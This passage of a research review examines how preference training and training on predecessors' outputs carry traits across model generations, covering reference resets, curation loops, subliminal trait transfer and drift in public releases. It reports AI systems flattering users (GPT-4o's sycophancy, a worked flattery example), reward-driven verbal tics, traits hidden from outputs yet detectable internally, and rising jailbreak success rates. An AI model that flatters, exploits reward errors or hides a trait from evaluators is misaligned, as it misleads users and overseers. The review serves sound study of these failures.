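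Results on real tasks were good but uneven. Starting from the Llama 3 8B base model, hard updates raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by GPT-4, from 18.2% to 27.7%. The 18.2% figure came from another team's published results, whose setup Gorbatovski and colleagues had copied. They also had GPT-4 compare Pythia models directly on 500 prompts. With 6.9 billion parameters, on summaries of Reddit posts, hard updates beat ordinary DPO 49.4% of the time and lost 41.0%, but soft updates won only 40.0% and lost 47.8%. With 12 billion parameters, both versions lost slightly more often than they won.

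The team then plotted answer quality against KL divergence from the SFT model for several values of β. Near the SFT model, fixed and moving references did about equally well. Further away, ordinary DPO got worse, while the versions with a moving reference reached a higher peak at a greater distance. Lowering β with a fixed reference did not match their quality. GPT-4 rated the answers to 150 provocative prompts, which is a narrow test, but the results are consistent with the idea that the path a model takes away from the SFT model affects its quality. The improvement had a drawback, because the better models had drifted further from the SFT model.

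### Coverage collapse under a fixed reference

Huang, Jiang and colleagues have since given the argument for resets a mathematical basis. They ask whether training makes good use of what the base model can already do, and they measure that by its coverage:

C_base = E[ 1 / π_base(best responses | x) ]

C_base is the average number of tries, across prompts, that the base model takes to produce a top-scoring response, so lower is better. If the model succeeds one time in ten on every prompt, C_base is 10.

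Coverage may not improve even when the average reward does. For example, suppose the best response to a prompt has a reward of 1 and the base model produces it 10% of the time. A safe response has a reward of 0.9 and appears 50% of the time. The remaining 40% is spread over thousands of responses that have a reward of 0, so the average reward is 0.55.

REINFORCE, the basic method that PPO and GRPO build on, raises each response's underlying score in proportion to its probability times how far its reward exceeds the average. That product is 0.10 × 0.45 = 0.045 for the best response and 0.50 × 0.35 = 0.175 for the safe one, so the safe response's score rises almost four times as fast because it is more common. After one such step, the average reward has risen to 0.58, but the probability of the best response has fallen to 9.5%. Once the safe response dominates, the best one is rare and its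 reward is only 0.1 above the average, so its updates become tiny and the average reward hardly changes for a long time.

Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse and prove that it can be extreme. They construct a problem in which the base model needs at most six tries to find a best response, so best-of-n sampling from it would find one in a handful of tries. Before REINFORCE can come within ε of the best possible reward and stay there, it must pass through a policy whose expected number of tries is exponential in 1/√ε. Cutting ε to a quarter of its value doubles the exponent. Training time grows at least in proportion to the number of tries. The proof uses exact gradients, so sampling noise does not cause the collapse.

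In this problem, no value of β lets a KL penalty towards the base model prevent the collapse while still allowing the policy to improve much. The policy can get within ε of the best reward only if β is about as small as ε. A penalty that weak strongly constrains the policy only once the best response has already become exponentially rare. A stronger penalty would protect coverage but keep the policy too close to the base model.

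### Resets as mirror descent

Resets let a developer use the strong penalty and still make progress. Huang and colleagues analyse a procedure that sets the reference to the current policy, trains towards the optimal policy for that reference, and then repeats. This is an approximate form of mirror descent, an optimisation method that keeps each new step close to the last one. They write η for 1/β, so a small η means a strong penalty. If training solves every round exactly, the shortfall from the best possible reward after t rounds is at most

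log(C_base) / (η t)

The shortfall thus shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rounds and grows only logarithmically with the number of tries the base model needs to produce the best response. With η at 1 and a base model that needs ten tries, 24 rounds are enough to bring the shortfall below 0.1. If the base model needs a thousand tries, 70 rounds are enough, which is only about three times as many.

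If each round could be solved exactly, a single round with a much weaker penalty would work just as well as repeatedly replacing the reference, but each short round is easier to solve. For a simplified version of PPO with resets, the number of gradient steps needed grows roughly as 1/ε³ instead of exponentially. This result assumes that the model's pretrained features stay frozen during training and that the reward is linear in them.

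Real rounds are never exact, and their errors compound from one to the next. Huang and colleagues prove that a chain of T rounds still works if each new policy ends up within

1 / ( 64 · C_base · T² · log(eT) )

nats of that round's exact solution. The final shortfall is then at most log(2 · C_base)/(ηT). On most prompts, every policy along the way also gives a best response at least half as often as the base model did.

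The tolerance is very strict. With a C_base of 10 and an η of 1, thirty rounds guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1 only if each round comes within about 0.0000004 nats of its target. Doubling the number of rounds cuts that tolerance by a factor of 4.6. The condition covers the worst case, so a chain that breaks it may still do well. Current practice is far from meeting it. Huang and colleagues note that trainers commonly take one to four gradient steps before moving to a new batch, and that many use no penalty.

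The analysis also suggests that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which appeared to have no reference, had one that moved with every iteration. Huang and colleagues point out that its loss compares the policy with its most recent version through the logarithm of the ratio between them. Minimising that loss keeps the policy near its predecessor, much as an explicit penalty would.

The proofs define the "best" responses as those with the highest reward, whether or not they are actually good. In the earlier flattery example, the top-scoring responses are the flattering ones, C_base is 10 and η is 1. The theorem then guarantees that the chain comes within 0.1 of universal flattery after 24 rounds (it actually took five). Resets here preserve coverage of flattering responses. Huang and colleagues have therefore shown that small steps accumulate efficiently towards whichever responses score highest. This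 is a strong argument for resets when a program can check the answers, but a much weaker one when the reward comes from a model of human taste.

### Resets with an imperfect reward model

Ackermann and colleagues tested resets with a learned reward model in their 2026 work on gradient regularisation. In the first set of experiments, models summarised Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. As in the group's 2025 work, an 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of summaries and judged the results. This time it labelled about 278,000 pairs. In the second set, models followed general instructions from AlpacaFarm, and GPT-4.1 nano did the labelling and judging. All runs used a version of GRPO, and the figures are win rates against a reference answer.

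| Task | Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| TL;DR | Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| TL;DR | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| TL;DR | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen 2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

On summaries, resets improved three of the four models by 8 to 16 points, and the smaller Pythia model with resets beat the larger one without them. These gains are well beyond PPO's 2.7-point standard deviation in the group's 2025 experiments on the same task. On AlpacaFarm, resets gave no consistent gain, and the largest model did worse. One reason may be that those runs were short, at 500 to 1,000 gradient steps with early stopping, whereas resets worked best on summaries when they were many steps apart.

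The researchers tuned β separately for each method. For the Pythia models, they tried values from 0.03 to 0.10 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. The successful runs with resets therefore constrained each step several times more strongly. The mirror-descent analysis favours this combination of resets and a stronger constraint.

None of the fixed values of β tested matched the resets. A schedule that kept the original reference and divided β by the round number beat a constant β but also fell short of the resets. In theory, the schedule and the resets have the same optimal policy in every round, so the difference must come from how training approaches that policy.

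Ackermann and colleagues propose that resets steer the policy towards regions where the reward model is more accurate. If the reward model scores one of two nearly identical summaries far higher than the other, the high score is probably a mistake, because real quality rarely changes so abruptly. A policy that exploits such a mistake sits on a sharp peak, where a slight change to its weights would lose much of the reward. On a flat peak, slight changes make little difference, and the score is less likely to depend on such a mistake. Gradient descent is known to drift towards flatter regions by itself, mostly late in training.

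Their measurements fit this account. After each reset of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the reward climbed quickly and the gradients grew. Once the reward levelled off, the gradients shrank again, and so did the sharpness, which the researchers measured by making 32 random changes to the weights and recording the largest loss of reward. The reward model's errors on the policy's current answers also fell, so the next round started from a policy that the reward model judged more accurately. This explains why the researchers kept training after the reward stopped rising. It may also explain why a schedule for β does less, since a schedule does not hold the policy in the region it reached in the last round.

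The mechanism would also explain a result that is hard to reconcile with the earlier work on Trust Region DPO. When Ackermann and colleagues added resets to DPO, two of the four models improved by one or two points and the other two got slightly worse. They suggest this is because DPO has no separate reward model and therefore no sharp peaks for resets to avoid. That explanation is speculative and doesn't account for the large gains on Llama 3.

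If flatness is what matters, a developer can aim for it directly by penalising large gradients. Ackermann and colleagues did this without a KL penalty or reference, and got the best result for every AlpacaFarm model, including 59.2% for the largest. When they repeated the whole pipeline for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with different reward models, resets did slightly better only with the most accurate one.

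The theory behind the mechanism doesn't closely match language models, because it assumes continuous actions with random noise around them and a meaningful distance between any two responses. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a reward model may have regions that are flat and wrong. They saw none in their experiments, but a mild preference for longer answers could well create one, since each extra sentence would add only a little reward. Flattery might have a similar effect. The mechanism could therefore do least to avoid the errors that a lineage is most likely to share from one generation to the next.

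### From one run to the next release

All of this evidence comes from resets within a single project, and most of it from a single run with one reward. ProRL is the closest to a series of releases, because the team changed the data and the reward between runs and each run built on the last. In the third run, answers suddenly became much longer because the model was repeating itself and failing to stop, so the team added a penalty for that in the next run. The model kept improving, which suggests that resetting the reference can still work when the training goals change somewhat.

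But the ProRL team had advantages that most developers of general assistants lack. Programs could check the answers, and the team tracked scores on the same held-out problems throughout training, so a decline in coding ability showed up at once. (Some of those problems came from the benchmarks used in the final evaluation, so the reported gains may be slightly optimistic.) A small increase in flattery is much harder to notice, and if nobody notices it, a reset makes the more flattering model the new reference.

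A change in the training goal can be a reason to replace the reference. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes training a model to reason in a new language by gradually raising the share of its reasoning that must be in that language. Near the end of the run, when almost all the reasoning must be in the new language, the researchers reset the reference and apply a KL penalty. A penalty towards the original model would have discouraged reasoning in the new language. Removing both the reset and the penalty lowered performance substantially, but the researchers did not test removing only one, so the effect of the reset alone is unknown.

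Successive releases may have goals that differ more than this, and a re-anchored chain is tuned toward the average of all its rewards so far. A developer who rewrites the guidelines for the fifth release presumably wants the model to follow them. With re-anchoring, the new guidelines would count for a fifth of the total, unless the new round has a weaker penalty or a larger reward.

A developer also needs a way to tell whether a reset helped. Ackermann and colleagues could tell because one gold model scored every summary by the same standard. But a company may change its annotators, prompts and reward model between releases. A higher score from the newest reward model could then result from the reset improving the answers, or from the lineage moving further along an error that all its reward models share.

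Wolf and colleagues, who had a gold score across rounds, found that continuing from the last policy was the worst of their three options. This may be compatible with the success on TL;DR, because Wolf's rounds were barely anchored and often ran past the peak in gold reward, whereas Ackermann's β with resets was thousands of times larger. Even allowing for different reward scales, the contrast suggests that a moving reference helps when each step stays close to the reference and the policy is good at the time of the reset.

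A developer can get most of these benefits without anchoring each release to the previous one. Every advantage that Huang and Ackermann describe comes from resets during training, and a run can include as many resets as it needs while still starting from the original base or SFT model. The next release can start from that same model, with new resets and a corrected reward. Starting over discards the computation already spent, which is considerable for a long run. Saving that computation is a good practical reason to continue from the last release, but the reset experiments do not show that continuing produces a better model than training afresh.

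## Do traits persist when models train on their predecessors' outputs?

A release built on a newly pretrained base model inherits no tuned weights or tuned reference model, but it can still pick up its predecessor's habits through the training data, as happened with excessive apologies in Llama 3's early rounds. A trait usually holds steady or fades when a new model only imitates its predecessor's outputs, but it grows when people or reward models keep choosing outputs that show it.

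### Choosing among outputs acts like a reward

The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from images that people preferred. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when developers repeatedly train a new model on the pictures users picked from the previous one.

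In their model, each generation produces K candidates, and a person picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the candidate's reward. The next generation trains on the picks alone. If it fits them perfectly, then

π_k(y) = π_(k−1)(y) · H(y)

where H(y) is K times the average chance that output y wins against K − 1 other samples from the same model. H is never more than K, so with four candidates no output can become more than four times as common in one round.

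In the earlier example, the first model flatters 10% of the time and flattery earns a reward of 1. A user who sees one flattering and one plain answer picks the flattering one 73% of the time. Training on choices between two answers raises flattery to 14% after one round and 47% after five. With four answers to choose from, flattery reaches 80% after five rounds.

As K grows, H(y) approaches exp(r(y)) divided by its average over the current model's outputs. This limit is exactly the update for a lineage that re-anchors each generation to its predecessor with β = 1, so k rounds match one RLHF run from the first model with β = 1/k. Flattery again reaches 94% after five rounds. This happens without training a reward model or running reinforcement learning, and the new model may share no weights with the old one.

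Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r), where r is the reward, rises every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The average stops rising only when all the remaining outputs earn the same reward, so the variance falls to zero. If the first model gives the highest-reward outputs some probability, the loop converges to the first model restricted to those outputs.

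One experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, an image generator made 50,000 pictures, and simulated choices determined which 2,500 were kept for training. When the reward was a classifier's probability that a picture showed an airplane, the generator collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. A second reward, the classifier's confidence in its answer whatever the class, was meant to favor no class. But the class proportions grew steadily more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

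### Mixing original data back in

The developer can limit this movement by including data from a fixed source in every round, such as human work or samples from the first model. If α is the fixed source's share of the training data, the update becomes

π_k(y) = α · π_ref(y) + (1 − α) · π_(k−1)(y) · H(y)

In the flattery example with two candidates, the first model's outputs can serve as the fixed source. Flattery settles at 16% if they make up half the data and at 79% if they make up a tenth. Without them, it approaches 100%.

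Ferbach and colleagues prove a general bound for a loop that starts at the reference, provided α is greater than (K − 1)/K:

KL(π_k ‖ π_ref) ≤ log[ α / (1 − K(1 − α)) ]

With four candidates and 90% original data, the total divergence never exceeds 0.41 nats. The proof also shows that, because H is at most K, no output in this case can become more than 1.5 times as common as it was under the reference. The limit stays the same however many rounds the developer runs and however wrong the reward is, so it restores the kind of guarantee that re-anchoring removes.

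However, it requires a lot of original data. The share must exceed half with two candidates and three quarters with four. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, training on a mix with two thirds real images kept the class proportions roughly even, while the average reward rose at first and then levelled off.

A pretraining corpus could plausibly meet such a condition, since any one predecessor's outputs are probably a small part of it. Fine-tuning data often could not meet it. Llama 3's, for example, was mostly model-written answers, typically picked from many candidates.

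### Curators who differ or change their minds

Real users disagree, and Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, model this by adding random variation in taste to each choice. With many candidates, an output's success depends on the average of exp(reward) across that variation, which favours divisive outputs. An answer that everyone values at 1 averages 2.7 on this measure, while one that half of users value at 0 and half at 2 averages 4.2, so the second is favoured even though both have a mean reward of 1.

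Training only on selected outputs still converges, but Zhao and colleagues prove that the end point is unstable. If two answers tie, the slightest advantage for one will eventually eliminate the other. When the original data's share, α, exceeds (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of candidates, there is a single end point, and each round leaves at most a fraction K(1 − α) of the gap to it. With four candidates and 90% original data, at most 40% of the gap remains after each round. It is still an open question whether the loop converges with smaller shares and a finite number of candidates.

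Users' preferences may also shift towards whatever the models produce. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users whose tastes move a little towards the average output after each round. Without original data, any output with a large enough early lead, both in the model and in users' tastes, takes over completely, which Wei and colleagues call "winner lock-in". In their CIFAR-10 experiment, when users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. Cats took over in a similar way when users initially preferred cats.

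The proof shows that, with enough original data, the loop has the same end point wherever it starts. Its sufficient condition requires more than 99.7% original data, even when users choose only as sharply as in the flattery example. In both runs, 90% original data kept the classes close to even, though users chose far more sharply than in that example.

The choice of original data matters too. Wei and colleagues tried to keep each of four image classes above 8% of the output. An even mix of real images failed when it made up half the training data, but a mix weighted towards the classes at risk succeeded with only a third. A developer who knows which behaviour is disappearing could similarly weight human-written examples towards it.

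Developers also train models on the outputs of other companies' models. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) analyses networks of models that train on one another's outputs and finds that this tends to make them more alike.

### Imitation without selection

With only one candidate there is nothing to choose, so H is 1 and a perfect imitator keeps every trait at the same strength. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested how closely language models follow this prediction. They gave a model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and a superstitious optimism they called "lucky". They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on that model's answers, and repeated the process. GPT-4o-mini scored each trait's strength from 1 to 100.

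Traits mostly held steady or faded. With enough data per cycle, one trait persisted for at least 20 cycles without growing. Growth of 15 points or more occurred, but small changes in the setup could prevent it. The lucky trait grew when the team used 24 examples to instil it and 30 or 40 answers per cycle to pass it on. With 26 initial examples, it had almost vanished by the sixth cycle. In a separate test, base models trained on documents instead of conversations, and the trait grew in 12 of 270 trials. Strong growth usually ruined the writing, and one model with the lucky trait ended up answering almost entirely in emojis.

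DPO gave a different result. Roe and colleagues marked the latest model's answers as preferred and the initial model's as rejected, which imitates users who always like the newer version better. Traits grew reliably when each cycle continued from the previous model's weights, in some runs until they could grow no further, but mostly did not grow when each cycle restarted from the initial model. The only restarted setup that showed growth used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and its scores stopped rising after the second cycle.

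Each cycle used its starting model as the reference, so the reference changed between cycles in the continuing runs but stayed fixed in the restarted runs. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the moving reference from the effect of the inherited weights. It does show that a trait can stay roughly constant when only data pass between generations, yet grow under the same kind of preference when the weights and reference are also passed on.

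### Traits that the data never mention

Filtering out text that openly shows an unwanted trait may not be enough to stop one model from passing the trait to another, as Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts one of their experiments, in which they instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal. They called this subliminal learning. It occurred reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and they also found it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

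The teacher's obsession slightly changes how often it writes particular numbers, or in what order. Training adjusts the student's weights to reproduce those patterns. If both models started as copies of one model, the adjustment can also move the student towards the teacher's other behaviour. Cloud and colleagues proved a limited version of this. A small enough training step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, cannot move such a student away from the teacher as measured by the teacher's training objective.

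A student model may pick up a trait related to its teacher's instead of the same one. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that a teacher told to love emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 678 of 900 combinations of trait and training setup, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. A developer who tests a new model only for its predecessor's exact trait could therefore miss the one it picked up.

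### Ten generations of owls

Those experiments stop after one step, but *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed a trait for ten steps. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the teacher, on 90 question-and-answer pairs in which every answer mentioned owls. The teacher then continued 30,000 number sequences, and a filter kept only the answers made up of digits, spaces and basic punctuation. A fresh copy of the original model trained on the remaining answers and then generated the numbers used to train the next fresh copy, so only the teacher trained on text about owls.

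The researchers asked each generation 20 questions, such as which wild animal it would like to observe for an hour. They asked each question three times and counted the answers that mentioned owls. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers.

Three of the four owl lineages passed the trait to the first student. In the fourth, the teacher mostly answered the number task in words, so the filter left only 444 training examples. Its student mentioned owls about as rarely as the original model did. The team confirmed that the amount of data mattered by cutting a successful teacher's data to 444 examples, which reduced how often the student mentioned owls on a separate set of questions from 37% to 4%.

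The three-out-of-four result can't be used to estimate how often traits are passed on, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the successful teachers for producing many usable sequences. Teachers that differed only in their random seed all mentioned owls in every test answer, but the share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. Two teachers with larger trainable add-ons had such a strong owl preference that they mentioned owls in most of their number answers. The filter removed those answers, and these teachers' students showed almost no trace of the trait.

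| Generation | Answers that mention owls, three successful lineages | Internal shift, as a share of the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 56% | about 75% |
| 10 | 21% | about 58% |

Nearly half the owl mentions disappeared in the first step, when the training data changed from owl text to numbers. After that, each generation lost an average of about 10% of what remained, slowing from about 14% over the first five generations to about 7% over the next five. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the rate would reach zero or settle above it.

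The table's last column comes from a probe of the models' internal activations. For each lineage, the team took the average difference in activations between the other two owl teachers and the original model, then measured how far each student had moved in that direction. This movement shrank much more slowly than the behaviour. If the fitted curve continued, the movement would still be 45% of the teacher's value after 100 generations, although that is a long way to extrapolate from ten.

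Vo and colleagues tested the tenth-generation students without the default system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. The students mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, but the probe still gave a positive reading on every question. The paper calls this silenced expression, meaning that a trait remains detectable inside a model but does not appear in its answers.

A positive reading does not prove that the model still has the trait, because the failed lineage also gave positive readings with the usual system prompt, as did a decoy probe unrelated to owls. The researchers therefore took the difference between each tenth-generation student and the original model and added it at high strength to the original's activations. Still without the system prompt, the original then mentioned owls in 19% of its answers. Differences from the failed lineage, or from a control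 lineage that never had an owl teacher, had no effect.

The most likely explanation is that every generation trained with the default system prompt, so the behaviour became tied to it. A developer who tested the model under a different prompt could wrongly conclude that the trait was gone. The probe would be hard to use as a general safeguard, because building it requires the original teachers, and the alternatives require knowing which trait to look for.

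### Do teacher and student need the same starting weights?

Every student in the owl experiment started as a copy of the same model as its teacher. A release built on a new base model starts from different weights than its predecessor, so which traits it can inherit through subliminal learning depends on whether the effect requires shared starting weights.

Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to transfer traits between different models, which suggested that transfer depends on the models sharing the same starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) offers an explanation. A model with a preference for owls might write certain numbers more often because its training data connected those numbers with owls. Or the link might be an accident of its weights, in which case a model with different weights would have different accidental links and could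 not pick up the preference from the numbers.

To test whether the signal relies on learned meanings, researchers added random noise to the weights of a Gemma and a Llama model and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the signal did rely on learned meanings, the noise should have weakened it. Instead, the transferred preference became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This is good evidence that sharing accidental features of the weights helps transfer, but weaker evidence that it is necessary, because teacher and student always had the same noise.

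Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what the teacher and student models shared. They used small base models from two open families, Pythia and OLMo, including versions that differed only in their random initial weights or in the order of their pretraining data. As before, students trained on filtered numbers from a teacher with a favourite animal, while control students trained on numbers from models without one.

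| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and data | 37% | 2.5 |
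| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer was statistically clear in every row, so shared starting weights are not necessary, but they make a large difference. The gains between different models were usually small, even though the last column leaves out runs that failed to beat every control. A few were large, up to 61 points between Pythia models that differed in both initial weights and data order. The strongest of these Pythia results often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, which a developer would notice. Training did little such damage in OLMo.

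Part of the signal may lie in how often the teacher uses each number, which is simpler than Hadley and Gultepe's account suggests. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the teacher's answers with a random draw that preserved only these frequencies. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained. In OLMo, only 5% to 36% remained, and earlier studies of larger, instruction-tuned models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. The share of the signal that lies in number frequencies therefore seems to vary from model to model.

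Transfer between different models was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, a method that developers increasingly use in post-training. Transfer occurred in 26 of 30 pairs, including combinations of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. But much of this signal was explicit, because the teacher's probabilities covered the animal's name even though the training text did not mention it. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the calculation, almost nothing passed from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million.

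A related dispute is whether the effect depends on the training method. Most of these experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect depends on LoRA, and according to Vo and colleagues, the effect disappeared in that study when training updated all the weights. However, Tang and colleagues found the effect when training all the weights of the smallest Pythia model. It remains uncertain how strong the effect would be in a large commercial model trained this way.

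### What a new base model changes

In Tang and colleagues' experiments, a new base model weakened the hidden transfer of traits but did not stop it. If transfer required shared starting weights, a new base model would remove every hidden trait at once, and only releases tuned from the same pretrained model, as successive point releases may be, would be exposed. Testing whether a new model can pass a trait to a copy of itself would not show how much it could pick up from its predecessor. The smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them.

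A hidden trait would probably fade quickly over several changes of base model if each change weakened it as much as most of the changes in these experiments did. This is a guess, because none of the experiments chained different base models together. They also tested little beyond a liking for particular animals, colours or trees. Ordinary prose may transmit more of a trait than numbers do, and Tang and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered text.

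Traits that appear openly in the data can pass to a new model without a hidden channel. A new base model can learn flattery from flattering answers whatever its starting weights, and selection can then strengthen even a small remaining tendency. If a change of base model cut flattery to 1%, five rounds of choosing among many candidates, with the same preference for flattery as before, would bring it back to 60%.

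## What do successive public releases show?

Public releases show no general trend. Some habits have grown over several versions and others have disappeared, while harmful behaviour has increased in some model families and decreased in others. The best-documented case of growth comes from OpenAI, whose models mentioned goblins increasingly often between late 2025 and spring 2026. A badly designed reward encouraged the habit, which outlasted the feature the reward was meant for. But OpenAI has not published enough to show whether a KL reference helped carry the habit from one release to the next.

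### Goblins from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which nobody found especially alarming.

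With GPT-5.4 the words became more common again, and a second analysis found that they clustered in responses using "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. This option told the model to be a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT.

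The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

OpenAI had applied that reward only when the prompt included the Nerdy instructions. Yet as creature words became more common in responses to those prompts, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses to prompts without the instructions. The closed form for a round of RLHF does not predict this. It treats each prompt separately, so a reward on one set of prompts should leave the optimal answers to all others unchanged. But a real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a habit it learns in one setting can appear in others. A KL penalty on ordinary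 prompts would discourage this spillover, but OpenAI does not report whether it used one.

The habit then also spread through training data. OpenAI describes a loop in which the model's outputs contain more creature words, some of those outputs become fine-tuning data, and training on them makes the words even more likely. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become tics, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

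OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then used creature words less often. The company also removed the faulty reward and filtered those words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentioning creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

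### How did the habit reach GPT-5.5?

A small preference in one reward produced a habit that grew over several releases, much like the shared error in the flattery example. It is harder to tell how the habit passed from one model to the next, because OpenAI does not disclose any of the models' starting weights or reference policies.

Inherited weights probably do not explain the last step, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*, OpenAI trained a new base model for this release, which it had not fully done since GPT-4.5. An older model could still have served as the KL reference, since the penalty compares probabilities rather than weights, but OpenAI does not mention this in its account.

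The fine-tuning data is a more plausible route, since it contained the words. But the faulty reward may also have been in use during GPT-5.5's training, and it could have produced the habit again even in a model that had inherited nothing. Two training runs could distinguish these explanations, one with the old fine-tuning data and a corrected reward, the other with clean data and the old reward. OpenAI does not report such a test.

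The steps from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 are even less clear. If none of these models had a fully retrained base, OpenAI could have trained each one from its predecessor's tuned weights, or started all of them from the same pretrained model.

### Was GPT-4o's sycophancy a slow build-up?

A year earlier, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The rollback is a rough test of whether sycophancy had built up over many updates, because going back one version would then have removed only the latest increase. In the flattery example, going back from the fifth generation to the fourth lowers the rate only from 94% to 86%.

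OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a change closer to a single jump than to compounding drift. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and three days later began a full rollback to the earlier version, which it said gave more balanced responses.

OpenAI's description of its training also suggests that a single update was at fault. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training. It says post-training takes a pretrained base model and applies supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If every update followed that procedure, none inherited tuned weights from the one before.

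The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback "in this update". These influences added up within one round of training rather than across generations.

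Sycophancy in GPT-4o may have been rising slowly before the bad update. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for a while, and some of the fine-tuning answers came from existing models. OpenAI's release process didn't include a sycophancy test, so the company has published no scores that would show whether earlier updates had been getting worse. Still, one bad update explains the episode better than a gradual increase does.

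The way the update got through review is more worrying for anyone concerned about gradual drift, because a change a fifth as large would have been even easier to miss. Offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

### Harmful behaviour rises in some families and falls in others

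In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same 726 hostile prompts to older and newer models from four companies. Half of the prompts were text only, and the rest combined text with an image. Human annotators rated how harmful the answers were. The attack success rate, meaning the share of attacks that drew a harmful answer, rose by 8 percentage points for GPT (from 19% to 27%, a relative rise of about two fifths) and by 10 for Claude. It fell by 7 points for Mistral's Pixtral and 5 for Alibaba's Qwen. The paper reports these percentage-point changes as percentages.

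The result for GPT is less clear than the headline figure implies. Success rose from 9% to 27% with image prompts but fell from 30% to 26% with text-only prompts. These numbers come from the paper's appendix, and the main text gives lower ones for GPT-4o, about 7% with images and 4% without. The number of annotators also changed, from 17 for the older models to 12 for the newer ones. Ford and colleagues still estimate that GPT-5 is more harmful than GPT-4o on image prompts after adjusting for differences between annotators, but they caution that their statistical model did not fully converge.

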